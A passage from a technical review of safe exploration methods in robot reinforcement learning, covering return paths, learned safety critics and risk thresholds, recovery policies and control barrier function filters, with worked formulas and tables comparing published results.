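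A return path of a few steps is too short to show whether an action helps with the task. SafeMPC therefore also plans a longer *performance path*, and both paths must begin with the same command. Koller and colleagues give an example in which planning the two separately fails. A robot starts at 0 on a line of whole numbers, where negative positions are unsafe, and earns 2 points at −1 and 1 point at +1. A planner that ignores safety would move to −1. If a separate safety mechanism replaces that move with the closest safe command, the robot stays at 0 forever. Planning both paths together moves it to +1, the best safe position.

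The main test used a simulated cart that had to balance a pole while driving along a rail. The goal was at 2.6 and the rail ended at 3.0, so the cart could overshoot by at most 0.4. It began with no data and learned over eight episodes, and the researchers repeated this six times. They compared SafeMPC with a chance-constrained planner that planned only the performance path, without a return path. The cost measures distance from the goal in the last episode, averaged over successful attempts.

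| Steps in the performance path | Failures, chance constraint only | Cost, chance constraint only | Failures, SafeMPC | Cost, SafeMPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.5% | 282 | 0% | over 1,000 |
| 10 | 10.4% | 164 | 0% | 661 |
| 15 | 18.7% | 153 | 0% | 163 |

When planning 5 steps ahead, the planner without a way back could not predict the crash. At 15 steps, it often found no solution and had no backup plan. SafeMPC never failed, but with short performance paths it was safe partly because it made little progress towards the goal. The comparison at 15 steps is the most useful in the table because SafeMPC's cost was only 7% higher than the other planner's.

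Each failure rate comes from 48 attempts, so even a setting with no failures could have a true failure rate as high as 6%. The researchers also designed SafeMPC's backup controller from the true equations of the cart, which would not be available for a real robot. A controller based on a poor model might not hold the robot in the safe region, in which case returning there would be unsafe. Koller and colleagues did not vary the chance constraint's risk level, ε, when comparing designs, so their results don't show how a stricter ε would have affected the baseline's high failure rates.

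### Turning exploration down near a limit

Many reinforcement learning methods explore without planning for information at all. They add random noise to the command that the current policy recommends and learn from what happens. Okawa, Sasaki and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Exploration Method for Reinforcement Learning under Existence of Disturbance*, adjust this noise at every step according to how close the robot is to a limit:

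- If the robot is inside its limits and the predicted next state leaves enough room, it explores, with the noise scaled to fit the room available.
- If it is inside its limits but has too little room, it stops exploring and uses a cautious command that is likely to keep it inside.
- If it is outside its limits, it follows a short sequence of commands that brings it back with high probability.

For a single limit, the robot may explore if the noise satisfies:

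v + e + k·√(b²s² + w²) ≤ limit

Here v is the predicted next value, e is the largest possible error of the model, s is the standard deviation of the exploratory noise, b is how strongly the command affects the value, w is the standard deviation of the disturbance, and k is the Gaussian multiplier. For a pendulum with a speed limit of 6 rad/s, b = 1, e = 0.2, w = 0.1 and k = 2.24, s can be at most 0.34 when the predicted speed is 5 rad/s. Above a predicted speed of about 5.58 rad/s, the model error and the disturbance leave no margin for exploratory noise, so exploration stops.

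The chance constraint is joint over all the limits but applies to each step separately. Because the robot may need a few steps to recover from a violation, the method aims for a higher probability than the engineer specified. For example, if two limits must hold jointly with 95% probability and recovery takes two steps, each limit must hold with a probability of about 98.7%, which gives the k of 2.24 above.

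Okawa and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pendulum and a simulated robot arm, with limits on how fast the joints could turn. They ran training ten times on each, with 100 episodes per run. At every step, the share of episodes within the limits was at least the required probability. An earlier version that ignored disturbances fell below that probability, though both versions learned the task. The researchers counted violations of speed limits, so the results don't give a collision rate.

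This method needs an approximate linear model, a bound on that model's error in every possible state, and the exact distribution of the disturbance. It does not need training on simulated robots, as the method of Lew and colleagues does, or a supplied safe controller, as SafeMPC does. For a pendulum, the error bound follows from sine never exceeding 1. For a robot driving over unfamiliar ground, an engineer might have to choose a bound so large that the method would rarely allow exploration.

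The noise can also come from a planner that accounts for the constraint. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Chance-constrained Model Predictive Control* (2021) uses such a planner to guide a policy during training. An action drawn from the planner's safe distribution has a probability ε of leading to an unsafe state, and lowering ε makes exploration more cautious. The method also penalises the policy for unsafe behaviour, so that it learns to act safely without the planner. According to the paper, shrinking the safe set slightly can bring violations close to zero in practice, because it gives the robot a buffer in which to recover from a bad action. The size of the buffer then affects safety as much as the choice of ε.

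### Later methods

*ActSafe* (2024) applies the information-seeking objective to whole policies. In each episode, the robot uses whichever policy has the largest total model uncertainty along its expected path, chosen from a set of policies that the method considers safe. This resembles Info-SNOC at ρ = 1, but comes with a guarantee on the rate of learning. After N more episodes, the largest uncertainty that any policy in the original safe set could encounter is at most proportional to:

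√(c²·g/N)

The confidence factor c and the information term g both grow as data accumulate. If they grow slowly enough, quadrupling the number of episodes roughly halves this limit. The guarantee covers only the states that safe policies visit, so the model may remain inaccurate elsewhere.

Two methods from 2026 use similar ideas. Vignola and colleagues test a policy against every plausible model, much as Lew and colleagues plan for every θ in the confidence region. Wendl and colleagues use a fallback controller for the same purpose as SafeMPC's way back to safety. Both 2026 methods limit the expected safety cost. Koller and colleagues objected to such limits in 2019 because a robot can keep its average cost low and still have large violations.

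## Learned estimates of collision risk and the thresholds set on them

Most of the methods described so far predict the robot's motion and calculate the risk from that prediction. Without a dynamics model, a robot can learn the risk directly from earlier attempts. A neural network called a *safety critic* is trained on those attempts to estimate the probability that a proposed action in a given state will lead to a failure. This suits robots that work from camera images, because engineers can rarely specify how the images will change or which ones indicate danger.

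A robot driving too fast towards a wall may be unable to avoid it long before it hits. Marking only the moment of impact as unsafe would therefore give the warning too late. Safety critics spread the label back to earlier steps with a recursion:

Q_risk(x_t, a_t) = c_t + (1 − c_t)·γ·E[Q_risk(x_{t+1}, a_{t+1})]

Here x_t is the state, a_t is the action, and c_t is 1 if the robot has failed at step t and 0 otherwise. E averages over the possible next states and actions, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. Training computes both sides of the equation for recorded steps and adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between them. After a crash, these updates first raise the estimate for the action just before it, then for the one before that, and so on.

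Expanded, the recursion is the sum over k of γ^k times the probability that the robot first fails k steps from now. With γ = 1, this is the probability of failing at all. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, get this result by assuming that every episode ends at its first failure. If episodes continued, a robot could collide several times in one episode, and adding up its failures would give the expected number of collisions, which can exceed 1. The factor 1 − c_t in the recursion also stops the count at the first failure. The result is still the risk under one particular policy, so it changes as the robot learns.

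With γ = 1, however, the recursion may not have a unique solution. For a robot that circles forever in open space, it reduces to Q = Q, which any number satisfies. With γ = 0.9 it becomes Q = 0.9Q, whose only solution is zero. *λ-Reachability* (2026) gives a similar reason for discounting a related safety measure, and notes that the undiscounted value returns as γ approaches 1. According to *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026), the discounted value exactly describes an episode that stops at random with probability 1 − γ after each step. At γ = 0.9, such an episode lasts ten steps on average.

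### What a threshold permits

The engineer chooses a risk threshold, ε_risk, and the robot refuses any action whose estimated risk is higher. Suppose γ = 0.9 and ε_risk = 0.2. An action that leads to a certain collision 16 steps later scores 0.9¹⁶ = 0.185, so the robot allows it even if the critic is perfect. The table shows how much risk the same threshold permits when the collision is a different number of steps away.

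| Steps until the possible collision | Highest collision probability that passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 22% |
| 5 | 34% |
| 10 | 57% |
| 15 | 97% |
| 16 or more | 100% |

The threshold therefore works more like a warning distance, and is not a risk level in the sense of δ. One step later, the certain collision is 15 steps away and scores 0.206, so the robot does not continue towards it. This may be too late for a robot that stops slowly. The floating robot that Lew and colleagues tested needs 4 seconds to stop from 0.1 m/s, but if its critic ran ten times a second, a warning of 15 steps would leave it only 1.5 seconds.

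The threshold also misses small, steady risks. A robot with a 2.7% risk of failure at every step always scores just under 0.2, so it never exceeds the threshold, but it would fail in about 94% of 100-step episodes.

### Choosing another action

Three methods from 2020 established the approach. In one of them, SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning), the robot draws several actions from its policy, discards those whose estimated risk is above the threshold, and picks from the rest in proportion to how likely the policy was to choose them (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020, *Learning to be Safe*). If none remains, the robot takes the action with the lowest estimated risk.

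The critic is pre-trained on an easier task in a setting where failures do little harm, such as a simulator. During pre-training, the robot favours actions just below the threshold, because their outcomes show most clearly where the boundary lies. The critic learns only from recent runs of the filtered policy. If it also learned from the random runs at the start, it would rate careful actions as dangerous because of the reckless ones that followed them.

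All the tests were in simulation. A four-legged robot practised walking at 0.3 m/s for 500,000 steps and then learned to walk at 0.4 m/s. It fell about 5% of the time while learning the faster gait, and about three times as often without a critic. In a navigation task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, the failure rate during learning was about 1%. A robot hand learning to rotate a cube dropped it less often with this method than with any other tested, but an unconstrained policy rotated it better. These rates exclude failures during pre-training.

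Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the discounted probability of failure stays within the threshold throughout the second phase, but the proof requires an exact critic and pre-training data that cover everything the robot later does. It also assumes that any action that can cause an immediate failure does so with a probability above the threshold. A foot that slips on one step in a hundred would break this assumption at a threshold of 0.1. The researchers say their experiments do not rely on these assumptions.

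### Handing over control

Recovery RL splits the work between two policies. The *task policy* pursues only the reward, and the *recovery policy* tries only to lower the critic's estimate. The method works as follows:

1. Record the robot violating its constraints, and use the data to train the critic and the recovery policy.
2. At each step, let the task policy propose an action.
3. If the critic's estimate is at most ε_risk, carry out the action. Otherwise, carry out one from the recovery policy.
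4. Add the result to the data and update the critic and both policies.

The task policy learns as though its proposed action had produced the result, even when the recovery policy acted instead. This relabelling means it can learn that proposing a refused action gains nothing. Without relabelling, the robot rarely completed its task.

Thananjeyan and colleagues collected most of the initial data by steering the robot into the nearest obstacle. They recorded 10,000 steps in a simulated maze, including 1,163 violations. For a simulated gripper that had to lift one block without toppling others, they recorded 20,000 steps, including 363 violations. The gripper did much worse without pre-training but still did well with only 1,000 recorded steps. Switching off updates to the critic and recovery policy during training did less harm than skipping pre-training, so most of the benefit came from data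 collected before the robot began its task.

The main measure was the number of successes divided by the number of violations. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher in simulation than the next best of five earlier methods. But this ratio is a poor guide to total damage, because a robot with 1,000 successes and 100 collisions scores about the same as one with 100 successes and 10 collisions. Recovery RL was also among the methods with the fewest violations in every simulated task.

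Recovery RL was also tested on a physical robot, the da Vinci Research Kit, a cable-driven surgical system with delicate arms and imprecise control. Using only images from an overhead camera, the robot had to bring the tip of its instrument within 2 mm of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles. The critic's training began with 6,000 recorded steps, 649 of them with violations. Over three runs per method, Recovery RL achieved about three times the next best method's ratio of successes to violations, and it generally had more successes and fewer violations. The hardware comparison included only two alternatives, an unconstrained policy and one trained with a penalty on estimated risk.

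Unlike most violations in simulation, none of the surgical robot's violations happened while the recovery policy was in control. The critic had rated the action as safe enough each time, so a better recovery policy would not have helped. In the simulated block-lifting task, the recovery policy was already in control for at least 95% of violations. The critic had flagged the risk, but the robot could not avoid the failure, perhaps because the critic flagged it too late.

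### Overestimating risk on purpose

An underestimate of risk lets a dangerous action through, so in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) train the critic so that it tends to overestimate the risk of unfamiliar actions. They add a term to the training objective that raises the estimates for actions the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions already in the data. The robot draws up to 100 actions until it finds one with an estimate below the threshold. If all are above it, the robot takes the action with the lowest estimate.

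This method can start without any recorded failures. It also adjusts its threshold after each round of training:

ε_risk = (1 − γ)·(χ − failure rate in the previous round)

The engineer chooses χ, the highest acceptable share of episodes that end in failure, so χ corresponds to δ. With γ = 0.99, χ = 0.05 and a failure rate of 2%, the threshold is 0.0003. If the failure rate rises above χ, the threshold becomes negative, and no probability can be below it.

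The threshold may matter less than one would expect from the formula. In the implementation that Bharadhwaj and colleagues describe, the robot takes the lowest-scoring action below the threshold, or the lowest-scoring action overall if none is below it. Both rules pick the lowest-scoring action overall, so ε_risk would have no effect on which action the robot takes. The limit χ also affects how the policy is trained, through a penalty that grows while the estimated risk is too high.

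In five simulated tasks, including driving around traps, pushing a block and walking on four legs, the method reduced failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. It is less clear how much the deliberate overestimation contributed, because performance was nearly the same with all three weights the researchers tried for the added term, even though the largest was 100 times the smallest.

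They also prove that the total number of failures grows only with the square root of the number of training steps if χ shrinks at the right rate, so four times as much training would roughly double the number of failures. The proof requires a critic that overestimates the risk by enough, and the researchers acknowledge that the guarantee does not hold early in training, when the critic is still inaccurate.

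### What changing the threshold does

Thresholds are hard to compare between studies because the studies use different discount factors. The table converts some published settings into the greatest distance from failure at which a perfect critic would still reject an action that is certain to lead to it.

| Method and task | γ | ε_risk | Furthest certain failure refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQRL, bridge | 0.65 | 0.1 | 5 steps ahead |
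| SQRL, walking | 0.7 | 0.1 | 6 steps ahead |
| Recovery RL, maze | 0.5 | 0.15 | 2 steps ahead |
| Recovery RL, lifting a block | 0.85 | 0.35 | 6 steps ahead |
| Recovery RL, surgical robot | 0.55 | 0.05 | 5 steps ahead |

The threshold for lifting a block is seven times the threshold for the surgical robot, but the warning distances differ by only one step. A higher discount gives earlier warnings, but Thananjeyan and colleagues found that raising it too far produced high estimates across so much of the space that safe and unsafe states became hard to tell apart. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, however, tested discounts of 0.98 and 0.995 on a simulated cart with a pole and found no significant effect on the number of failures.

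Srinivasan and colleagues compared thresholds of 0.05 and 0.2 on the bridge task, with random noise added to the robot's actions. At 0.05 the robot took the long way around the lava, and at 0.2 it crossed the bridge. The choice was consistent across trials, so the threshold changed how much risk the robot took, but the researchers do not report failure rates for the two settings. With the discount listed for this task, the stricter threshold extends the warning from three steps to six. The researchers also compared thresholds of 0.05 and 0.15 during pre-training to see how steadily the robot learned.

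Thananjeyan and colleagues varied the threshold in the block-lifting task while keeping the discount fixed. Violations stayed relatively low and task success did not drop much over a range of thresholds. This makes the method easier to set up, but it also means adjusting the threshold within that range gives an engineer little control over the number of violations.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues gave the clearest response by varying the limit χ instead of using a fixed threshold. A stricter limit led to fewer failures and slower learning in every task. Even at χ = 0, there were quite a few failures early in training, which they attribute mainly to errors in the critic. The failure rate dropped below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes.

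None of these tests provides a curve for converting a threshold into a failure rate. Engineers therefore have to set the threshold by trial and error, which itself causes failures. Srinivasan and colleagues recommend tuning the threshold and discount during pre-training, because tuning them on the real task would be unsafe. This works only to the extent that the pre-training task resembles the real one.

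### Failures missing from the data

A critic can learn to predict only failures similar to those in its data. If a robot fails in one episode out of 1,000, there is a 37% chance that its first 1,000 episodes contain no failure for the critic to learn from. The lowest risk levels are therefore the hardest to estimate from the robot's own experience, and engineers have to cause failures on purpose or find them in a simulator.

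Early in training, a critic can overestimate or underestimate risk. Srinivasan and colleagues found that a new critic rated most actions as likely failures and rejected many useful ones. They reduced the problem by assuming, when updating the critic, that later actions would come from the unfiltered policy. The critic then estimates the risk of a different policy from the one that controls the robot. Bharadhwaj and colleagues instead saw early failures that the critic should have prevented. Adding 1,000 labelled samples to the initial data lowered the failure rate in their car task.

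Recovery RL did much worse when other researchers tested it without pre-training. In *SafeRL-Kit*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained its critic from scratch on simulated driving, with a discount of 0.99 and a threshold of 0.1. With these settings, a perfect critic would reject any action that made a collision certain within the next 229 steps. The car still had about 14 unsafe steps per episode, more than with any of the four other safe learning methods tested, although it also had the highest success rate, at 78%. The researchers suspect that errors in the critic were the main cause. They also let episodes continue after a violation, so the lack of pre-training was not the only difference from the original test.

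### When pre-training decides the outcome

A robot can also complete its pre-training in simulation and keep the resulting safety policy fixed. In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025) first train a policy to return the robot to a calm state from many starting points. A second policy then learns to reach a variety of goals, and the safety policy takes over when the risk becomes too high. The idea is that balance works the same way everywhere, so a robot that has learned to stay upright can do so in places it has never visited.

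The thresholds here are numbers of steps, not probabilities. The critic estimates how long the safety policy would need to reach a calm state, and the safety policy takes over if the average of the worst 10% of predicted outcomes exceeds the threshold. Because the critic's score is discounted, it can be converted into a number of steps. If each calm step earns one point, discounted at γ = 0.99, the highest possible score is 100, and a score of 49.5 means the robot needs 70 steps to become calm. A second critic estimates how close the robot will come to failure, and the safety policy also takes over if that is too close.

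The main test used a simulated cart that had to reach goals on a rail without dropping its pole or leaving the track. The researchers pre-trained four safety policies for 2 million steps each, then used each in three training runs of 500,000 steps with the same thresholds. One safety policy led to no mistakes in any of its three runs, while the worst led to more than 25. Episodes lasted at most 500 steps, so each run had at least 1,000 episodes. The highest count, 27 mistakes, is therefore under 3% of episodes. That is low for a robot learning from scratch, but the difference between zero and 27 came mostly from how the pre-training turned out.

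Changing the thresholds also had a large effect. In each row below, the safety policy takes over when the estimated time to calm is above the first number and hands control back when it is below the second.

| Thresholds for the cart | Mistakes during exploration | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| 30 and 30 steps | None in any run | Very few |
| 70 and 30 steps | 0 to 27 per run | About 70% |
| 70 and 70 steps | By far the most | More than at 70 and 30 |

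An unconstrained method reached about 98% of the goals but made far more mistakes. On a simulated drone, the best variant tested made at most 7 mistakes per run. Using the same threshold in both directions was safest for the drone, while separate thresholds seemed to make it less stable. Whether a pair of thresholds works well may therefore depend on the robot.

At 70 and 30 steps, every mistake on the cart happened after the safety policy had taken over. In a typical case, the critic's five networks gave widely differing estimates just before the failure, which suggests that pre-training had included few similar situations. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues propose using these differences as a warning and training the safety policy further during exploration.

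### Newer recovery methods

*SEVI* (2026) uses such a warning. Its recovery policy takes over when either the predicted risk or the critic's uncertainty about it exceeds a threshold. The method sets both thresholds using recorded data held out from training. The uncertainty threshold could help with failures like those on the surgical robot, where the critic rated dangerous actions as safe, provided that the critic's uncertainty is high when its risk estimates are wrong.

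A robot that returns to its task too early may immediately need to recover again. *DUGM-R* (2026), a method for robot navigation, returns control only after the risk score has fallen well below the level that triggered the recovery. It also penalises the recovery policy during training if the robot fails soon after the handover. The risk estimator stays fixed while the recovery policy learns, so the policy has a stable target.

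Even an accurate risk estimate is of little use if the recovery policy often fails. In *SafeExplorer* (2026), recovery succeeded 97–100% of the time on two simulated walking robots but only 70–91% of the time on a third, a four-legged model called Ant. On Ant, an adapted version of Recovery RL and two other methods failed to learn the task, and the robot fell between 38,000 and 55,000 times. The paper describes a cycle in which the robot relies on recovery to get out of dangerous states, so it never learns to avoid them and keeps entering them.

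Practising recovery on a real robot is dangerous because each attempt has to start close to failure. SEVI therefore trains its recovery policy before the robot begins to explore, using demonstrations of a person steering the robot by remote control from near-failure states back to safety. The policy stays close to these demonstrations, which reduces the risk of untested manoeuvres but limits it to the kinds of danger the operators included.

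## Safety filters that correct actions during learning

A safety filter changes each proposed action as little as possible, whereas a recovery policy takes full control when the estimated risk gets too high. Many filters, including the one Nakka and colleagues added to their thruster robot, use a *control barrier function*. This function measures how far the robot is from breaking a safety condition, and the filter limits how fast that distance can shrink.

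### A robot approaching a wall

Suppose a robot drives straight at a wall while a learning algorithm proposes its speed. Let h be the remaining distance in metres, so the robot is safe while h ≥ 0. The barrier condition is:

dh/dt ≥ −α·h

Here dh/dt is the rate of change of the distance, and α is the *decay rate*, which the engineer chooses. If the robot approaches at speed v, then dh/dt = −v, so the condition becomes v ≤ α·h. With α = 1 per second, the robot may approach at up to 2 m/s when 2 m away, but only at up to 0.1 m/s when 10 cm away. For h to be a control barrier function, every safe state must allow at least one command that satisfies the condition.

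The filter picks the allowed speed nearest to the proposed speed v_p:

minimise (v − v_p)² subject to v ≤ α·h

The solution is v_p if that speed is allowed and α·h otherwise. With several constraints, the filter usually must solve a small optimisation problem at every step. For a single constraint, *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) uses a formula that gives the answer directly, so filtering thousands of simulated robots at once takes little computation.

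### Adding a risk level

A slope or a slipping wheel can make the robot approach faster than its command. Suppose a learned model predicts this extra speed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ, now in metres per second. The probabilistic version of the condition is:

Pr(dh/dt ≥ −α·h) ≥ 1 − ε

The steps that produced the safety margin also apply here, and they give:

v ≤ α·h − k(ε)·σ

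*Control Barriers in Bayesian Learning of System Dynamics* (Dhiman, Khojasteh and colleagues, 2020) derives the Gaussian version for a Gaussian process model that the robot updates as it drives. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (Mestres, Werner and colleagues, 2025) derives a distribution-free version and versions that use recorded disturbances.

A robot moving at speed v starts to brake when the distance h equals (v + k(ε)·σ)/α. The table lists h for v = 1 m/s, σ = 0.1 m/s and Gaussian errors.

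| Decay rate α | No uncertainty | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 per second | 2.00 m | 2.33 m | 2.47 m | 2.62 m |
| 1 per second | 1.00 m | 1.16 m | 1.23 m | 1.31 m |
| 2 per second | 0.50 m | 0.58 m | 0.62 m | 0.65 m |

Halving α doubles the braking distance, while reducing ε from 0.05 to 0.001 adds only about 12%. With the distribution-free multiplier and α = 1, the same reduction in ε increases the distance at which braking starts from 1.44 m to 4.16 m.

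In this condition, ε is the probability of approaching too fast at one moment, not the probability of a collision. A robot that breaks the condition 1 m from the wall can still slow down at the next step, so the collision rate can be far below ε. The collision rate also depends on α, which does not appear in the stated probability.

Mestres and colleagues prove that if a robot satisfies the condition at each of an episode's H steps, it stays safe for the whole episode with probability at least (1 − ε)^H. For this bound to guarantee a 95% chance of safety over 20 steps, ε must be at most about 0.0026. The proof assumes independent disturbances, so it does not cover a fixed error in a learned model.

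Mestres and colleagues simulated a four-legged robot moving along a corridor 1 m wide while random disturbances pushed it sideways. With ε = 0.1 and 20 steps, the theorem allows up to 88% of runs to be unsafe, but the observed share was much lower. They also tested a real robot on a sloping ramp covered with slippery plates. The robot slid out of the safe area both with no filter and with an ordinary barrier filter that ignored the disturbances. A probabilistic filter succeeded in four of five runs, but five runs are too few to estimate a failure rate. This filter also needed disturbance data from 5,000 steps on the same course, so the robot had to cross the dangerous ground before the filter could protect it there.

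### Limiting how fast the risk grows

A filter can also limit the rate of change of an estimated risk, which removes the need for a dynamics model. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Hierarchical Adaptive Chance-Constraint Safeguards*, train a safety critic to estimate the probability V of a future violation. Their method, Adaptive Chance-constrained Safeguards (ACS), then requires:

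expected V at the next step − V now ≤ F(δ − V now)

Here δ is the risk level, which Chen and colleagues call the tolerance, and F is a concave function that never exceeds its input. The simplest choice is F(q) = q. With δ = 0.2, a robot whose current risk is 0.1 may choose an action that raises its expected risk by up to 0.1. If its current risk is 0.5, the next action must lower the expected risk by at least 0.3. This limit on the change in risk replaces the chance constraint.

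The condition has the same structure as a barrier function, with δ − V in place of the distance to the wall. It also has a similar weakness, because there may be no single action that reduces the risk as quickly as the condition requires. The guarantee applies to the expected risk and depends on the critic's accuracy. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that without a dynamics model, no method can rule out failures during training.

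A policy trained with a penalty for breaking the condition proposes an action, and the method adjusts it in a few steps until the critic's estimate satisfies the condition. The researchers tested this on two real robots, with 50 episodes per method. A robot arm had to pick fruit without hitting a moving obstacle, and a humanoid had to reach for fruit with a natural arm posture.

| Method | Success, picking | Collisions, picking | Success, reaching | Collisions, reaching |
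|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained policy | 86% | 3.6 | 64% | 1.0 |
| Conservative safety critic | 42% | 1.74 | 44% | 0.62 |
| Unrolling Safety Layer, an earlier correction method | 56% | 0.88 | 52% | 0.48 |
| ACS, δ = 0.2 | 62% | 0.24 | 50% | 0.28 |

The collision figures are averages per episode. ACS had the fewest collisions on both tasks, but its success rates were too close to the earlier correction method's to tell which succeeded more often. The unconstrained policy completed more tasks than any safe method but had 15 times as many collisions as ACS when picking.

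Chen and colleagues also varied the tolerance on a simulated arm that had to reach a button without hitting an obstacle.

| Tolerance δ | Rate of safety costs | Task return (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no correction) | 0.05 | −222 |
| 0.6 | 0.02 | −178 |
| 0.2 | 0.0032 | −138 |
| 0.05 | 0.0028 | −196 |

Tightening the tolerance from 1 to 0.2 reduced safety costs by about 94%. Tightening it further to 0.05 made no measurable difference to safety, but it lowered the return and took more computing time. Errors in the critic's estimates could explain the remaining violations, since a tighter tolerance would not correct those errors.

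### What a policy learns when a filter overrules it

If the filter limits speed to 0.5 m/s, it changes proposals of 0.6 m/s and 3 m/s to 0.5 m/s, and both receive the same reward. The reward therefore doesn't train the policy to prefer the safer proposal. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this *action aliasing*. The usual remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the size of the correction, so that 3 m/s receives a lower reward than 0.6 m/s.

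Aliasing does more harm when the learning algorithm treats the filter as part of the policy and calculates how small changes to a proposal would affect the result. When the proposed speed is beyond the limit, changing it slightly does not change the executed action, so the calculated effect is zero and gives no information about which way to adjust the proposal.

*SAGE* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in simulations of three robots carrying a shared load through gates, corridors and a maze. A barrier filter adjusts all three robots' actions together, because each robot's movement affects the others. During training, a softer version of the filter moves proposed actions towards the safe set without forcing them all the way in, which preserves some of the signal that would otherwise be missing. The exact filter still controls every action the robots execute. A second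 change, *team alignment*, brings each robot's separate policy updates closer to an update calculated for the whole team.

| Method | Tasks completed | Collision steps per 1,000 | Loads dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 67.3% | 127.5 | 16.0% |
| Filter | 59.3% | 1.9 | 37.4% |
| Filter and soft training version | 67.7% | 1.4 | 25.6% |
| Filter and team alignment | 66.9% | 1.4 | 27.7% |
| SAGE (filter and both changes) | 71.0% | 0.5 | 20.8% |

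The plain filter removed 98.5% of collision steps but more than doubled the share of dropped loads. A correction that keeps one robot away from a wall may also pull the load out of another's grip. If the load is fragile, counting only collisions would overstate the filter's benefit. The changes to training restored task success, but SAGE still dropped more loads than the unfiltered robots.

Some collisions still occurred because the filter checks its constraints against a model that predicts only one step ahead. Li and colleagues say a known limit on the model's error could be added to the safety margin, and they claim no general safety guarantee without one. The filter also cannot enforce all its constraints when no combination of actions satisfies them all. The difference between 1.9 and 0.5 is uncertain because the plain filter's figure had a standard deviation of 3.3 across evaluation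 runs.

Li and colleagues also had two real humanoid robots carry objects with a person. In the two formations with reported measurements, the clearance from obstacles never fell below 9.1 cm. The trials show that the system can run on hardware, but there were too few to measure a collision rate.

### Filtering during training or only afterwards

An engineer can train a policy freely in a simulator and add the filter later, or filter its actions from the start. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) compared the two on a simulated drone that had to fly a figure eight. Its predictive filter looks for a safe sequence of future commands, but the same training methods work with barrier functions. The policies trained with the filter were also penalized for corrections and started each episode from a state that the filter had confirmed as safe. The highest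 possible return was 250.

| Training method | Training steps with a violation | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 82.8% | 200 | 222 |
| No filter, penalty for violations | 67.0% | 210 | 222 |
| Filter, correction penalty 1 | 0.22% | 214 | 31 |
| Filter, correction penalty 10 | 0.22% | 211 | 211 |
| Filter, correction penalty 100 | 0.22% | 202 | 202 |

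The policy with the best filtered performance was almost useless without the filter, because it had learned to rely on the corrections. A penalty ten times as large removed this dependence with little loss of performance. However, every policy broke the limits in testing without the filter, including those with the largest penalties, while none did with the filter on.

The violation rates without a filter are unusually high because the figure eight extended slightly beyond the permitted area, so an accurate flight had to break the limits. The filter would help less on a task that doesn't reward violations. Filtering also made each training step about five times slower, although the drone needed fewer steps to learn.

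Yang and colleagues separated the effects of the filter and the penalty. Their simulated robot had to reach a goal among obstacles, and they tested each policy in 1,000 random layouts.

| Training method | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

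When tested without a filter, the policy trained with only a filter did worse than one trained with no protection. Adding the penalty during training largely fixed this, but removing the filter at test time still raised the failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%. Training with the penalty alone worked about as well, so the policy seems to have learned most of its safe behavior from the penalty. The filter mainly prevented violations during training. Training with both had a clearer advantage when the researchers added random errors to the robot's motion, with 91.7% success compared with 87.6% for the penalty alone.

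Yang and colleagues want to remove the filter because noisy position estimates and limited computing power make it hard to run on a humanoid. Without one, their real humanoid avoided obstacles, even when commanded to move towards them, and climbed stairs with 30 cm steps. They do not report a failure rate for these tests. For a robot that can run the filter, the results of both sets of simulations support leaving it on.

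A theoretical argument also favors keeping the filter. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove that training with a perfect filter does not reduce the best performance a safe policy can eventually reach, provided that the same filter remains in use. A perfect filter blocks an action only if it would leave the robot without a guaranteed way to avoid failure. The lower success rate with SAGE's plain filter does not contradict this theorem, because a one-step barrier filter can block safe actions.

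In simulated driving tasks, Oh and colleagues tested a filter that checked whether the car could still stop safely after each proposed action. It allowed no violations in five training runs per task. A filter that relied on a learned safety estimate allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred without a filter. With either filter, final performance was at least as good as without one.

### Where filters break

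Even a correctly solved filter problem can return an unsafe action if the model is wrong. Before testing on a real drone, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured prediction errors as large as 0.127, but they set the filter's error limit at 0.052 because there were many outliers. The filter therefore did not account for the largest errors they had measured. In the simulated training for these tests, which included random changes to the dynamics, filtered policies still violated their constraints in 2.7% to 11.9% of steps.

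*Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (2026) uses adaptive conformal prediction to estimate the error in the barrier condition directly. Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, learn the barrier function h as well as the dynamics. The engineer then doesn't have to design h by hand, but errors in the learned h can make an unsafe state look safe.

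The filter can also fail because the robot's actuators are limited. The condition v ≤ α·h works if the robot can change speed instantly, but a real robot must decelerate at up to α·v to follow it. The floating robot that Lew and colleagues tested could slow down by only about 0.025 m/s². At 0.1 m/s, it would need a decay rate α of at most 0.25 per second and would start braking 40 cm from the wall. With α = 1 per second, it would start braking at 10 cm, half the distance it needs to stop, and hit the wall at about 7 cm/s. Engineers can avoid this by including the braking distance in h or by using a *high-order* barrier function, which also limits how the approach speed changes.

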